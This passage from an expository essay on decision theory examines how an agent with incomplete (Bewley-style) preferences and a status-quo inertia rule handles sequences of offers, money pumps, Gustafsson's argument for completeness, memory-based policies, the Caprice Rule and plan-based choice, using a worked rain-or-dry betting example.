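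This is arguably exploitation, because the counterparty profits from knowing how the agent decides. The agent has the same beliefs, tastes and available offers in both orders, yet it gets $1.60 less in one of them. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, warn that outsiders can easily manipulate a person with status quo bias if they can influence the reference point or how the choice is presented.

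Yet the agent ends with a holding that it prefers to S under every prior, whereas a money pump is certain to leave its victim with less than it started with. The agent also doesn't pass up anything it considers better, since D is worth less than R at the prior 0.6. Mandler's defence of inertia, that it shields agents from harm, still holds if harm means falling below the status quo, but this defence does not imply that the agent will get any particular share of the gains from trade.

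Part of the shortfall comes from not knowing the odds. Whichever holding the agent takes, it forgoes $1.60 if the true probability is at the wrong end of its range. An agent with the single prior 0.6 would end with R in either order, and it would still forgo $1.60 if the true chance of rain were 0.4.

The rest comes from the procedure. If the agent knew that both offers were coming, it could toss a fair coin and hold out for R on heads and D on tails. This gives it an average of 12 dollars whether or not it rains, so its expected shortfall is at most 80 cents across its range of priors. But if R comes first, holding out for D means declining R, even though R beats S. The inertia rule with a moving status quo doesn't allow this, because the agent ignores offers that have yet to arrive. Ignoring them makes sense if the agent has no reason to expect another offer, but is harder to defend if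 it does.

"Exploitation" is therefore a strong word for what happens in this example. The counterparty takes a larger share of the gains from trade, as a better-informed seller often does. Control over the order of offers could also benefit the agent. Apesteguia and Ballester note that when a person's choices depend on the starting point, others can manipulate those choices to increase the person's well-being. An adviser who knew that the chance of rain was 0.4 could present D first, and the agent would gain $1.60 without needing to hear the forecast.

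### Choice from lists

Economists have studied this kind of procedure as *choice from lists*, in which a person sees the alternatives one at a time instead of as a set. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) consider rules that select one item from every possible list. One rule, which they call *successive choice*, comes from earlier work by Salant. The person stores the first item in a "register", compares each new item with the stored one, and replaces the stored item if the new one "rejects" it. If rejecting means being unanimously better, and S is the first item on the list, successive choice is the inertia rule with a moving status quo.

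An agent can also reject an offer because it adds a bonus to the value of whatever is in the register, an example given by Rubinstein and Salant. Suppose an agent with the single prior 0.5 adds a bonus of 1 dollar. It leaves S for R or D, since 12 is more than 11, and then keeps whichever it took, since 12 is less than 13. Its choices among S, R and D again match those of Bewley's agent, but the two would respond differently to an offer of (10.50, 10.50). Bewley's agent would leave S for it because it pays more in every state, while the agent with the bonus would decline because the gain of 50 cents is smaller than the bonus.

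Rubinstein and Salant ask when a rule for choosing from lists amounts to ordinary preference maximisation. Under their main condition, *partition independence*, splitting a list in two, choosing from each part and then choosing between the two winners must give the same result as choosing from the whole list. They prove that a rule meets this condition exactly when removing an unchosen item leaves the choice unchanged.

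They also prove that a rule satisfies partition independence if and only if it maximises a complete and transitive ranking and, within each group of tied items, always chooses the first on the list or always chooses the last. An employer who grades all the candidates and hires the earliest applicant with the top grade follows such a rule.

Bewley's agent satisfies this condition when the only holdings are S, R and D, because it treats R and D as the employer treats two equally good candidates. The agent violates it when Q is added. From the list S, Q, D, R, the agent ends with R. Without Q, it ends with D, even though it did not choose Q from the full list. No complete ranking with a fixed tie-breaking rule can produce both choices.

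Rubinstein and Salant show that partition independence holds if and only if, for every way of randomising the order, removing some options never makes a remaining option less likely to be chosen. Bewley's agent violates this condition. If S always comes first and the other offers arrive in random order, the agent ends with R two-thirds of the time when Q is available but only half the time when Q is removed.

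Often an observer can see the options and the final choice but not the order, as when a student picks a graduate school after considering several in private. Rubinstein and Salant therefore collect every item that a person would choose from a set under at least one order. If the choice rule satisfies partition independence, these collections obey the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Under this axiom, if a person could choose either of two items from one set, and could choose one of them from another set that contains both, they could also choose the other from that second set. Bewley's agent violates the axiom. From S, Q and D, it can end with Q or D. When R is added, it can still end with D but no longer with Q, because it prefers R to Q.

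Güney (2014), in *A theory of iterative choice in lists*, studies a procedure that compares the "current survivor" with the next item on the list, and characterises the choices it can produce. An observer who does not know the order can use the paper's test to check whether a person's choices could have come from the procedure under some order. Güney also covers *primacy* and *recency* effects, which favour items near the beginning and the end of a list respectively. The inertia rule favours the first of two incomparable offers. If the agent instead accepted every incomparable swap, the last offer would have the advantage, but the agent would risk the losing trades that Mandler describes.

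*Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2021) models almost exactly the agent in this example. The decision maker goes through a list, compares the status quo with the next alternative, and keeps the status quo whenever the two are incomparable. Mu characterises all the choices that this procedure can generate and, for any given set of choices, all the preferences that could explain them.

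The second problem arises because declining an offer reveals little. An observer who sees the agent keep R when offered D learns only that the agent does not prefer D to R. The agent might prefer R, or it might be unable to compare the two. If the agent also keeps D when offered R, the observer can rule out a strict preference either way. But a tie would produce the same choices, and the observer needs a third holding, such as Q, to rule out a tie.

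An earlier version, Mu (2019), *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences*, applies the same procedure to amendment voting, where each new candidate runs against the current winner. Whoever sets the order of the votes has the same kind of power as the counterparty who chooses between R and D.

When a procedure records only the final choice, complete preferences make the order irrelevant except in ties, but order may still matter in other procedures. In *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026), a planner chooses the order in which a voter sees the alternatives, and the voter approves each one that is acceptable and strictly better than everything seen before. A voter who prefers D to R and finds both acceptable will approve both if R comes first, but only D if D comes first. The order can therefore reverse an election result even if the voters' preferences stay the same.

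### When the last choice becomes the next reference point

Apesteguia and Ballester let an agent choose repeatedly from the same set, whereas choice from a list usually involves one pass and one final choice. Each choice becomes the reference point for the next. The agent ranks the options separately for each reference point and does not consider how its current choice will affect later ones. Its *final choices* are the options it can keep choosing in the long run, including any it keeps moving between.

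They apply this framework to Masatlioglu and Ok's theory of status quo bias, in which the agent uses a completion to choose among the options that beat the status quo. They show that such an agent never goes round a strict cycle, but its final choice may depend on its starting point and the order in which it meets the options.

Suppose the agent ranks improvements using the single prior 0.45. If it starts with S and is offered R and D together, it takes D. If it starts with R, it keeps R, because D does not beat R under every prior in its set. The order of offers also matters when the agent starts with S. If only R is available at first, the agent takes R and keeps it when D becomes available. If D is available before R, the agent ends with D.

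The completion helps the agent only when several improvements are available at once. If R and D arrive separately, the agent never uses the completion to choose between them, because the first to arrive is already the status quo when the second is offered. The order of offers can therefore still affect the outcome if the agent uses the completion only to break deadlocks among improvements.

Apesteguia and Ballester then ask what happens if the final choice must be independent of the starting point. In their theory of status quo bias, this forces the ranking to be complete. If R and D are incomparable, an agent that starts with R keeps R and one that starts with D keeps D, so a single incomparable pair violates independence. Once every pair is comparable, the ranking that decides whether to leave the status quo coincides with the completion, and the status quo no longer affects what the agent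 chooses.

Reference points do not always have this consequence. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example with three options, x, y and z. The agent chooses y when its reference point is z, and is content with either x or y when its reference point is one of them. Its choice therefore depends on the reference point, but it can end up with x or y wherever it starts, because it is willing to move between them. An agent with status quo bias would instead keep whichever of two incomparable options it already held.

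Apesteguia and Ballester (2012), in *Choice by Sequential Procedures*, reach a similar conclusion by varying the order in which a person compares pairs. At each step, the person discards the loser of a pair and then compares another pair from the remaining options. In one of their examples, a person chooses 2 over 1, 3 over 2 and 1 over 3, and chooses 1 when all three are available. The procedure produces that last choice only if the person compares 2 and 3 first, discards 2, and then compares 1 with 3. They prove that choices are consistent with every order of comparisons if and only if those choices maximise a complete strict ranking. For choice with status quo bias, they can guarantee consistency only for a special class of orders.

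The incompleteness is harder to detect under a weaker standard. In *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, Bossert and Suzumura (2007) require only that each choice be at least as good as a reference option, which may be the previous choice. They prove that if a preference relation without cycles can explain a person's choices in this sense, a complete and transitive one can too. For instance, at the single prior 0.45, both R and D are better than S, so that prior is consistent with every swap Bewley's agent accepts here. But it does not explain why the agent with R declines D, which is worth 80 cents more at that prior.

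An agent could keep the order of R and D from affecting its final holding by using a single prior for every comparison. It would always end with D if that prior were 0.45, and with R if it were 0.55. If the agent has no grounds for favouring either number, choosing one settles the outcome as arbitrarily as the order of the offers did.

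## A cycle of offers: why the agent cannot be led back at a loss

The order of offers can determine whether Bewley's agent ends with R or D, but no order can take it back to where it started and leave it with less money. This matters because some philosophers argue that incomplete preferences expose an agent to such losses and are therefore irrational.

### The pump against cyclic preferences

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells the first published example, from 1955. A dean offers a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, an associate professorship at 5,500 and an assistant professorship at 6,000. The candidate starts with the full professorship but prefers the assistant post because it pays much more. The candidate also prefers the associate post to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each offers more prestige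 for slightly less money. The dean charges 20 dollars for each change. After three changes, the candidate has the full professorship again and is 60 dollars poorer, and the dean can start another round.

Bewley's agent has no such cycle in its preferences because they are transitive. A money pump therefore has to use pairs of options that the agent cannot compare.

### The pump against incomplete preferences

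Let R+ = (17, 9), which pays a dollar more than R = (16, 8) in either weather. R and R+ are both incomparable with D = (8, 16).

| Holding | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| R+ = (17, 9) | 12.20 | 13.80 |
| D = (8, 16) | 12.80 | 11.20 |
| R = (16, 8) | 11.20 | 12.80 |

Suppose a permissive agent accepts any swap that does not give it something worse than its current holding. It swaps R+ for D and then D for R, which leaves it a dollar poorer whatever the weather. If the trader then offers R+ in exchange for R and 90 cents, the agent accepts because it gains 10 cents in either state. The agent now holds R+ again, and the trader has collected 90 cents and can repeat the cycle.

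*Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto 2016) describes this three-trade pattern, which comes from Martin Peterson's 2015 argument against a rule proposed by Caspar Hare. Hare's rule lets an agent choose any option that ranks first in at least one completion of its preferences. The rule permits both losing swaps here because D ranks above R+ under the prior 0.4 and R ranks above D under the prior 0.6.

Kaivanto replaces Hare's rule with a vote among the possible rankings. The ranking is D, R+, R for priors below 0.4375, R+, D, R for priors between 0.4375 and 0.5, and R+, R, D for priors above 0.5. R+ comes first in two of the three rankings, so the agent keeps it. But the vote gives each ranking equal weight, and Bewley's agent has no weights to assign.

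The inertia rule stops the money pump without a vote. An agent holding R+ declines D because D is worth $2.60 less than R+ at the prior 0.6.

### Why accepted trades cannot add up to a certain loss

The inertia rule protects the agent against every pump of this kind, however long. Let h_0 be the agent's first holding and h_1, h_2, …, h_n its holdings after each accepted trade, with any fees already subtracted. Choose any prior p in the agent's set. The agent accepts a trade only if it raises expected utility under every prior, so each trade produces a gain at p:

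g_k = E_p[u(h_k)] − E_p[u(h_(k−1))] > 0.

When we add the gains, the intermediate holdings cancel:

g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n = E_p[u(h_n)] − E_p[u(h_0)].

The left side is positive. The right side would be zero if the agent were back at its first holding, and negative if it were back there less a fee, so neither can happen. The same reasoning rules out any final holding that pays less than h_0 in every state.

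The proof requires only that the agent prefers more money to less; its utility need not be linear. The proof applies to both swaps and additive offers, even if the agent foresees none of them. It rules out a guaranteed loss, but the agent can still lose money by chance. For example, an agent that swaps S = (10, 10) for R will have 2 dollars less if the weather is dry.

*Invulnerable incomplete preferences* proves a similar result for agents whose preferences need not be transitive. The result requires only that, whenever the agent finds each option in a chain at least as good as the next, it does not strictly prefer the last option to the first. Such an agent's preferences never force it into a sure loss, even if it considers only the current choice.

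### What a trader can still charge

A trader can still charge for a real improvement. Swapping S for R raises expected value by $1.20 at a prior of 0.4 and by $2.80 at a prior of 0.6, so the agent will pay any fee below $1.20. A fee of exactly $1.20 would leave it with (14.80, 6.80), which is worth no more than S at a prior of 0.4.

Splitting the move from S to R into stages does not increase the total the trader can charge. If the agent goes through Q = (14, 8), the trader can charge just under 40 cents for the move from S to Q and just under 80 cents for the move from Q to R. Whatever the route, an agent that ends with R must still prefer R less the fees to S, so the fees must total less than $1.20.

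The trader also cannot sell the same improvement repeatedly. An agent with R will return to S only if someone pays it more than $2.80, the amount it would give up at the prior of 0.6. A trader who paid the agent to return to S and then charged it for R again would lose more than $1.60 in cash each time.

### When the agent loses its current holding

The proof covers only trades that the agent can refuse, and an agent whose holding disappears has no status quo to keep.

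Suppose the issuer of R+ cancels it and lets the agent choose between D and (12, 12). These are incomparable, so the inertia rule doesn't determine the choice. If the agent picks D, the issuer can cancel that too and offer a choice between R and (12, 12). If the agent then picks R, it has gone from R+ to D to R without having the option to keep what it held, and it would now pay 90 cents to get R+ back.

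The cancellations cause this loss, and complete preferences would not prevent it. An agent with the single prior 0.5 values R+ at 13 dollars and D, R and (12, 12) at 12 dollars each, so it would also pay 90 cents to recover R+.

However, the agent needs another rule for forced choices. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, examine the worst-case ranking as a fallback. This ranking favours (12, 12) over R and D, whose lowest expected values are both $11.20. If only R and D are available, they tie, and the agent must still pick arbitrarily.

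### When the priors change between trades

The proof also assumes that the agent's set of priors stays the same. Suppose an agent has R and its set moves to the range from 0.1 to 0.2. D is now worth at least $4.80 more than R under every prior, so the agent pays $1 to swap. Its set then moves to 0.8 to 0.9, where R is worth at least $4.80 more than D, and it pays another $1 to swap back. It now has (14, 6), which is R less $2. A trader who knew these changes were coming could have charged almost $4.80 each time.

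The gains no longer add up because no prior supports both trades. If any prior stays in the set throughout, the gains at that prior still add up, and the agent cannot be led back at a loss. For example, a set that moves from 0.4–0.6 to 0.5–0.7 contains 0.55 at both times.

An agent with a single prior is more exposed to drift because any change replaces its only prior. If its probability of rain moves from 0.45 to 0.55, it will pay almost 80 cents to swap R for D before the change and almost 80 cents to swap back after it. An agent whose set of priors moves from 0.35–0.55 to 0.45–0.65 makes neither trade.

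Changing one's mind in response to evidence is different from drifting. Siniscalchi (2011) explains that, for an agent with a single prior, Bayesian updating ensures that a plan it considers best after receiving information was also best from its earlier point of view. *There are no coherence theorems* states the corresponding result for "Dutch books", sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Someone can induce an agent to accept a Dutch book if and only if the agent updates by a rule other than conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule.

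Bewley's agent can apply this rule to each prior separately. After the agent learns that an event E has occurred, the prior p assigns any event A the probability

p(A given E) = p(A and E) / p(E).

Bastianello and colleagues cite a proof that, for Bewley's ranking, updating prior by prior is equivalent to satisfying both *consequentialism* and *dynamic consistency*. Under consequentialism, the agent ignores what options would have yielded in states it now knows to be impossible. Under dynamic consistency, the agent finds f at least as good as g after learning E if and only if, before learning E, it found "f if E occurs, otherwise g" at least as good as g.

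Suppose a forecast is right 80% of the time, whichever weather is coming. If it predicts dry weather, the agent's range of 0.4 to 0.6 becomes roughly 0.14 to 0.27. If it predicts rain, the range becomes roughly 0.73 to 0.86. An agent with R will pay a dollar for D after a dry forecast and keep R after a rain forecast. Before hearing the forecast, it preferred this plan to keeping R regardless, because the plan has a higher expected value under every prior.

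The same is true of any series of trades in response to evidence. Under each original prior, every trade the agent might accept has a positive expected gain, so the expected gain is still positive when averaged over what the evidence might show. A trader therefore cannot design a scheme that loses the agent money whatever happens. The agent can still lose money on some sequences of evidence. Strong signs of dry weather followed by even stronger signs of rain could lead it to pay 2 dollars in total to trade R for D and back again, but a trader could plan on this only by knowing the evidence in advance. Gustafsson excludes schemes that rely on such knowledge from money-pump arguments, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

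When an agent updates prior by prior, evidence may not narrow its range. *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium* (2019) models markets of Bewley agents over several dates. It finds that agents who update this way keep to their trading plans, but that new information can create new uncertainty under some updating rules. A rule based on maximum likelihood prevents this new uncertainty.

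Nor does updating prior by prior protect an agent that trades on the worst-case ranking. Bastianello and colleagues give an example in which climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, may be low, medium or high. Experts put the probability of "low" at one third but do not know how the remaining two thirds divides between "medium" and "high". A pump against the worst-case ranking can use these probabilities:

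1. An agent starts with a ticket that pays 10 dollars if sensitivity is low or high. Its lowest expected value is about $3.33, because "high" may be very unlikely. A ticket on medium or high is worth about $6.67 under every prior, so the agent pays a dollar to swap.
2. The agent then learns whether sensitivity is high. If it is, both tickets pay 10 dollars, and the agent has wasted a dollar.
3. If sensitivity is not high, the new ticket pays only on "medium", which may now be very unlikely, while "low" has a probability of at least one third. The agent pays another dollar to swap back.

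Whatever the truth, the agent ends up 1 or 2 dollars worse off than if it had kept its first ticket. An agent that follows the inertia rule declines the first swap, because its current ticket is better under priors that make "high" very likely.

Bastianello and colleagues repair the worst-case ranking by adding priors that combine one expert's probabilities for the news with another's probabilities after the news. In the climate example, the lowest expected value of the ticket on medium or high is then close to zero, so the worst-case agent declines the first swap too.

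### When every prior is indifferent

If the agent also accepts swaps that leave its expected utility unchanged under every prior, it can return to a holding it traded away, but not at a loss. Two different holdings never tie in this way in the weather example, but they can if payoffs also depend on a coin that has a 0.5 probability of heads under every prior. A ticket that pays 2 dollars on heads then ties with one that pays 2 dollars on tails, and the agent may swap them back and forth indefinitely.

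Each gain in the sum is now zero or positive, so the total cannot be negative. If the trader charges even a cent for a swap between the two tickets, the swap becomes worse under every prior and the agent declines it.

### The argument that preferences must be complete

Gustafsson agrees that the R+, D, R sequence makes a poor exploitation scheme. Nothing forces an agent to continue once it has D, and if it stops there, the trader has merely exchanged one ticket for another. The sequence does, however, provide the first step in an argument for completeness. It relies on four assumptions about rational choice:

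1. It is irrational to end up paying for something you could have kept for free if you knew which offers were coming.
2. If an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational but a sequence of its choices is not, at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
3. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on options that the agent can no longer reach.
4. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact chooses later.

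The first two assumptions imply that an agent that knowingly trades R+ for D and then D for R makes an irrational choice somewhere. The third implies that trading D for R is not irrational, because R+ is no longer available and the agent does not prefer D to R. The irrational choice must therefore be giving up R+. The fourth implies that giving up R+ is irrational even if the agent then keeps D.

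Gustafsson concludes that rational agents take the precaution of avoiding a path that offers no prospect of anything better than they could have now and could lead, through choices that are not irrational, to something worse. In the R+, D, R sequence, this precaution has the same effect as inertia. But an agent that relied only on precaution could accept D if no further offer were coming, whereas Bewley's agent would still decline it.

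The second step uses the agent's precaution against it. In the weather example, an agent starts with R+ and knows it will receive up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

| Offer | What the agent gets if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | (16.50, 8.50), which is R+ less 50 cents |
| 2 | (16, 8), which is R |
| 3 | (8, 16), which is D |
| 4 | (7.50, 15.50), which is D less 50 cents |
| Declines all four | (17, 9), which is R+ |

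Gustafsson's agent reasons backwards from the end:

- At offer 4, it cannot compare D less 50 cents with R+, so it might choose either.
- At offer 3, declining could therefore leave it with D less 50 cents and could not lead to anything better than D. As a precaution, it takes D.
- At offer 2, it has a choice between R now and D at the next offer. These are incomparable, so it might choose either.
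- At offer 1, declining could therefore leave it with R, which is worse than R+ less 50 cents, and could not lead to anything better. As a precaution, it pays the 50 cents.

The agent has paid for a ticket it could have kept for free. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires someone with these preferences to take each step, so the preferences themselves must be irrational.

Bewley's agent declines all four offers and keeps R+. The first two offers pay less than R+ in every state, and the last two are incomparable with it. An agent that knows it follows the inertia rule doesn't need the precautions, because it can predict that it will keep R+ at the fourth offer.

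Gustafsson anticipates this reply. None of the four assumptions concerns what the agent expects to choose, so the argument for precaution applies even to an agent that is certain how it will resolve a deadlock. To avoid this conclusion, a defender would have to say that departing from the inertia rule at the fourth offer would be irrational. Gustafsson rejects this because only the agent's preferences among the options still open should guide its choice, and it has no preference between R+ and D less 50 cents.

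That claim goes further than the third assumption. What the agent owns is a fact about its present situation, so a rule can depend on ownership without referring to unavailable options. A defender of inertia can therefore accept the third assumption but deny that preferences are the only legitimate guide. The four offers support the defender, since the agent with the supposedly irrational rule pays nothing, while the agent that takes precautions loses 50 cents.

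### Avoiding the pump without inertia

An agent can also avoid the pump with a policy based on memory instead of inertia. *There are no coherence theorems* proposes such a policy while disputing a common claim in AI safety, that advanced AI systems must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing strategies worse than others available to them. Under this policy, the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it previously turned down. It may swap R+ for D, but it will then refuse R because it gave up R+ earlier. In the series of four offers, it would never take D less 50 cents after declining D, so it need not pay at the first offer.

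The post also proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the policy ruled out every option the agent could still reach except one, and the agent liked that one less than an option the policy ruled out. By transitivity, every option it could still reach would be worse than something it had turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would not have taken that path.

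*Invulnerable incomplete preferences* develops a similar rule and shows that an agent can follow it without its preferences becoming complete over time. This does not contradict Gustafsson, because the paper counts a pump as forcing only if the agent's own preferences compel each step, while Gustafsson also counts steps that rationality requires, including precautions.

Gustafsson objects to a memory rule because R+ is a sunk cost once the agent has swapped it for D. If R and D are now the only options, it is hard to see why a ticket the agent can no longer have should count against R. The inertia rule avoids this objection because it refers only to what the agent currently holds.

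### Whether refusing needs a reason

A different objection to the inertia rule is that declining D is also a choice, and since the agent does not prefer R+ to D, it seems to need some other reason to decline.

Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, gives an account close to Mandler's, in which keeping the status quo is a reasonable heuristic for avoiding suboptimal choices among options that the agent regards as incommensurate in value. *Choices without preferences* (2025) likewise holds that a rational analysis of incomplete preferences can explain status quo maintenance, and it finds the completeness axiom neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible.

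These defences justify the rule better than they justify each refusal. If an agent with R+ knows that D is the last offer, no trader can exploit it afterwards, so the danger of a pump gives it no reason to refuse. The case for refusing anyway is that the agent seldom knows that an offer is the last, and a rule with exceptions requires it to judge when they apply.

Inertia is also not the only rule that avoids the pump. Under the standard Kaivanto calls "outcome rationality", an agent is rational if its choices do not lower its welfare. *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) is one source for this standard. In the R+, D, R sequence, the inertia rule, the memory policy and maximisation with a single fixed prior all meet it. The inertia rule requires neither foresight nor a record of past offers, but it can make the agent miss a gain when the offers come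 in reverse, from R to D to R+.

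## A better holding reached only through an incomparable one

The inertia rule protects Bewley's agent from sure losses, but it can also keep the agent from a sure gain. Suppose the agent holds R = (16, 8) and a trader offers to swap it for D = (8, 16). A second trader will give R+ = (17, 9) for D, but deals only with people who already hold D. The two swaps would leave the agent with a dollar more, whatever the weather. The agent refuses the first swap because D is worth $1.60 less than R at the prior 0.6.

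Phone companies make offers like the second trader's when they reserve a discount for people who switch from a rival. An existing customer can get the discount only by leaving and coming back.

### Why the result for open swaps does not apply

When every offer is an open swap, the agent never ends with a holding that is worse under every prior than one it could have taken. If R+ were offered openly, the agent would receive the offer while holding R and would accept. But an agent holding R never receives the conditional offer, so R is a dominated outcome here because the agent could have had R+, which is better under every prior.

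The size of the bonus makes no difference. An agent that judges each offer separately would refuse D even if the second trader offered a thousand dollars more than R in each state.

The sequence from R to D to R+ reverses the money pump from R+ to D to R. Refusing D protects an agent that starts with R+ from losing a dollar, but it also denies an agent that starts with R the chance to gain one. Both agents face a swap between incomparable holdings, so a rule based only on the current swap treats them the same way.

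### Seeing the second offer coming

Suppose the agent knows about both traders. Before giving up R, it considers what it would do once it held D. At the prior 0.4, D is worth $12.80 and R+ $12.20, so it would refuse to trade D for R+. The first swap would therefore leave it with D, which it cannot compare with R, so it keeps R.

Planning to toss a coin at D would not help. An even chance of D or R+ is worth $12.50 at the prior of 0.6, which is less than R's $12.80.

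Foresight is enough only if the bonus exceeds $1.60. If the second trader offered (18, 10), worth $13.20 at the prior of 0.4, the agent would trade D for it. The agent could predict this, so it would make the first swap too.

An agent with a single prior never needs more than foresight:

| Agent that starts with R | Final holding without foresight | Final holding with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior 0.42 | D | D |
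| Single prior 0.45 | R+ | R+ |
| Single prior 0.55 | R | R+ |
| Set of priors, inertia at each step | R | R |
| Set of priors, inertia applied to plans | R | R+ |

Without foresight, a single-prior agent gets R+ only if its prior lies between 0.4375 and 0.5. Below that range, it prefers D to R+ and stops at D. Above it, the agent prefers R to D and keeps R. Complete preferences alone therefore do not guarantee the extra dollar. With foresight, the agent never ends with R. If it ranks R+ highest of the three holdings when it makes its plan, it will still prefer R+ to D once it holds D. Bewley's agent has no such guarantee, because it prefers R+ to R but not to D.

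### Treating a plan as the status quo

To reach R+, Bewley's agent has to accept D as a step toward it, then trade D for R+ even though R+ is not unanimously better than D. It can do both if it applies the inertia rule to plans instead of holdings.

The agent initially plans to keep R. The plan "swap R for D, then D for R+" ends in a unanimously better holding, so the agent adopts it as the new status quo. Once the agent holds D, stopping there would depart from the plan. Stopping is not unanimously better, because D is worth $2.60 less than R+ at the prior 0.6, so the agent goes on to R+.

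In *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*, Bewley also applies the theory to whole courses of action, or programmes. He calls a programme maximal if the agent prefers no other programme to it, and shows that achieving maximality may not require detailed contingent planning. By that standard, keeping R is not maximal when the agent could follow the two-step plan.

Philosophers call sticking to a plan in this way *resolute choice*, which Edward McClennen proposed in 1990. According to *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), a decision maker can always achieve an undominated strategy by enforcing the one it judged best at the start. The paper also identifies a fundamental problem, which is whether anyone could bring themselves to do this. The plan may require a step that the person would now rather avoid. This is less of a difficulty for Bewley's agent,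 which does not prefer D to R+ when it arrives at D, so the plan settles a choice that its preferences leave open.

It is harder to explain why the plan should count at all. Suppose two agents hold D and have the same beliefs and tastes, but one gave up R as part of the plan and the other has always owned D. When the second trader offers them R+, the agent with the plan accepts and the other refuses. Gustafsson's objection to the memory policy also applies here, because R is now out of reach. A defender can reply that an adopted plan is a fact about the agent's present situation, as ownership is. This reply is weaker for plans than for ownership, because ownership affects what the agent can do next, whereas an agent can drop a plan without losing anything.

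### When the second offer may not come

Suppose that R+ becomes available only with a known probability s, which does not depend on the weather, and that the agent will keep D if the offer fails to appear. At the prior 0.4, the plan is worth at least $12.20, which is more than the $11.20 that R is worth. At the prior 0.6, its expected value is

s × 13.80 + (1 − s) × 11.20 = 11.20 + 2.60s.

This exceeds R's value of $12.80 only if s is greater than 1.60/2.60 = 8/13, or about 0.62. At any lower probability, the agent cannot compare the plan with keeping R, so it keeps R.

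If the second trader pays a bonus of k dollars over R, the threshold becomes 1.60/(1.60 + k). So s has to exceed about 0.94 for a bonus of 10 cents, but only about 0.24 for a bonus of $5. The agent also has to be surer of the offer when it knows less about the weather. With a bonus of $1, the threshold falls to about 0.14 if the agent's priors run from 0.49 to 0.51, and rises to about 0.89 if they include every probability from 0 to 1.

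If the agent is also unsure of s, every value it takes seriously must exceed the threshold for it to give up R. An agent whose estimates of s range from 0.5 to 0.9 keeps R. One that cannot rule out s = 0 keeps R however large the bonus, because at that value the plan is worth no more than D. So when an agent knows nothing about future offers, applying inertia to plans leads to the same refusal as applying it step by step. This is a better defence of step-by-step inertia than the fact that it avoids money pumps, since other rules avoid them too.

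Such caution helps protect the agent against false promises. A trader who knows that the chance of rain is 0.6 could give the agent D in exchange for R, promising to offer R+ afterwards, and then never make the offer. The trader would gain $1.60 in expected value.

### Comparing whole sequences of trades

In a 2023 response to John Wentworth, who had suggested the same rule, the philosopher Elliott Thornley criticised inertia by pointing to cases like R, D, R+. Thornley, who also proposed the memory policy for avoiding money pumps, offered the *Caprice Rule* as an alternative. It forbids an agent from following a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something at least as good by all of the agent's standards and better by at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. For Bewley's agent, the standards are the expected values under its priors.

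An agent that starts with R can keep it, swap once and stop at D, or swap twice and finish with R+. The Caprice Rule excludes only the first of these sequences. It also implies the memory policy, since going from R+ through D to R is worse than keeping R+. Unlike the memory policy, it requires the agent to look ahead and not settle for one holding if it could go on to reach a better one.

Stopping at D is still allowed, because no available holding beats D. The agent would then have given up R because of an offer it later refused, and at the prior 0.6 it would be $1.60 worse off than when it started. Applying inertia to plans rules this out, because only one of the three sequences, the one that ends in R+, beats the starting holding. Inertia applied to plans is therefore the better rule for an agent that cares about protecting what it already has.

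Under uncertainty, Thornley has the agent predict how it would choose at each later point and treat the first swap as a lottery over the results. A more demanding test would require the swap whenever s is above zero. The argument for it is that D is not worse than R, and R+ is better, so swapping cannot turn out worse than keeping R and may turn out better. Thornley objects that this test produces cycles. Let D+ pay a dollar more than D in each state, and let R− and D− pay a dollar less than R and D. The test then implies that:

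- D beats an even chance of D− or R+.
- That gamble beats R.
- R beats an even chance of R− or D+.
- That gamble beats D.

Bewley's ranking avoids the cycle because it compares expected values under each prior. Both gambles have an expected value of $12 under the priors 0.4 and 0.6, so neither is comparable with R or D.

### A formal result about undominated plans

*Invulnerable incomplete preferences* proves that a rule for choosing plans can prevent an agent with incomplete preferences from accepting sure losses and from missing sure gains. The rule builds on *Strong Maximality*, which Bradley (2015) proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another, then any option that it finds exactly as good as one already eliminated. Bradley shows that some option always survives if and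 only if the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

*Dynamic Strong Maximality* applies this procedure to plans and adds the condition that, at each step, the agent may follow a surviving plan only if no other surviving plan was better from an earlier point of view. By the theorem for known offers, an agent that looks ahead, picks a plan, and reconsiders it at every step can reach exactly the holdings that were undominated at the start. From R, these are D and R+, the same two that the Caprice Rule allows.

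When chance affects which offers arrive, the proof assumes that the agent's preferences are stable and that the probability of any event is independent of what the agent plans to do after it. The independence assumption is unnecessary if the agent reasons backwards from the last offer. Its preferences do not determine what it would do at D, so it solves a separate version of the problem for each possible choice there. If it would stop at D, it is choosing between R and D, and may keep R. If it would go on, it is choosing between R and R+, and it swaps. It then compares the solutions and discards R because it prefers R+.

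The proofs for uncertain offers assume precise probabilities and several utility functions, whereas Bewley's agent has one utility function and several priors. This difference does not matter in the R, D, R+ sequence as long as no news about the weather arrives between trades, because each prior assigns each holding one number, as a utility function would, and the probability of the second offer is known.

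An agent that starts with S = (10, 10) and receives R and D as open offers can't settle the choice between them by planning. If it knows that both are coming, it can get either one, whichever arrives first. It prefers each to S but neither to the other, so it has no reason to wait for the second offer. If it takes the first improvement that arrives, the order still determines what it ends up with.

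### Whether agents can foresee their offers

Traders rarely know in advance which offers they will receive, so a critic can object that these rules work only in small, fully described problems.

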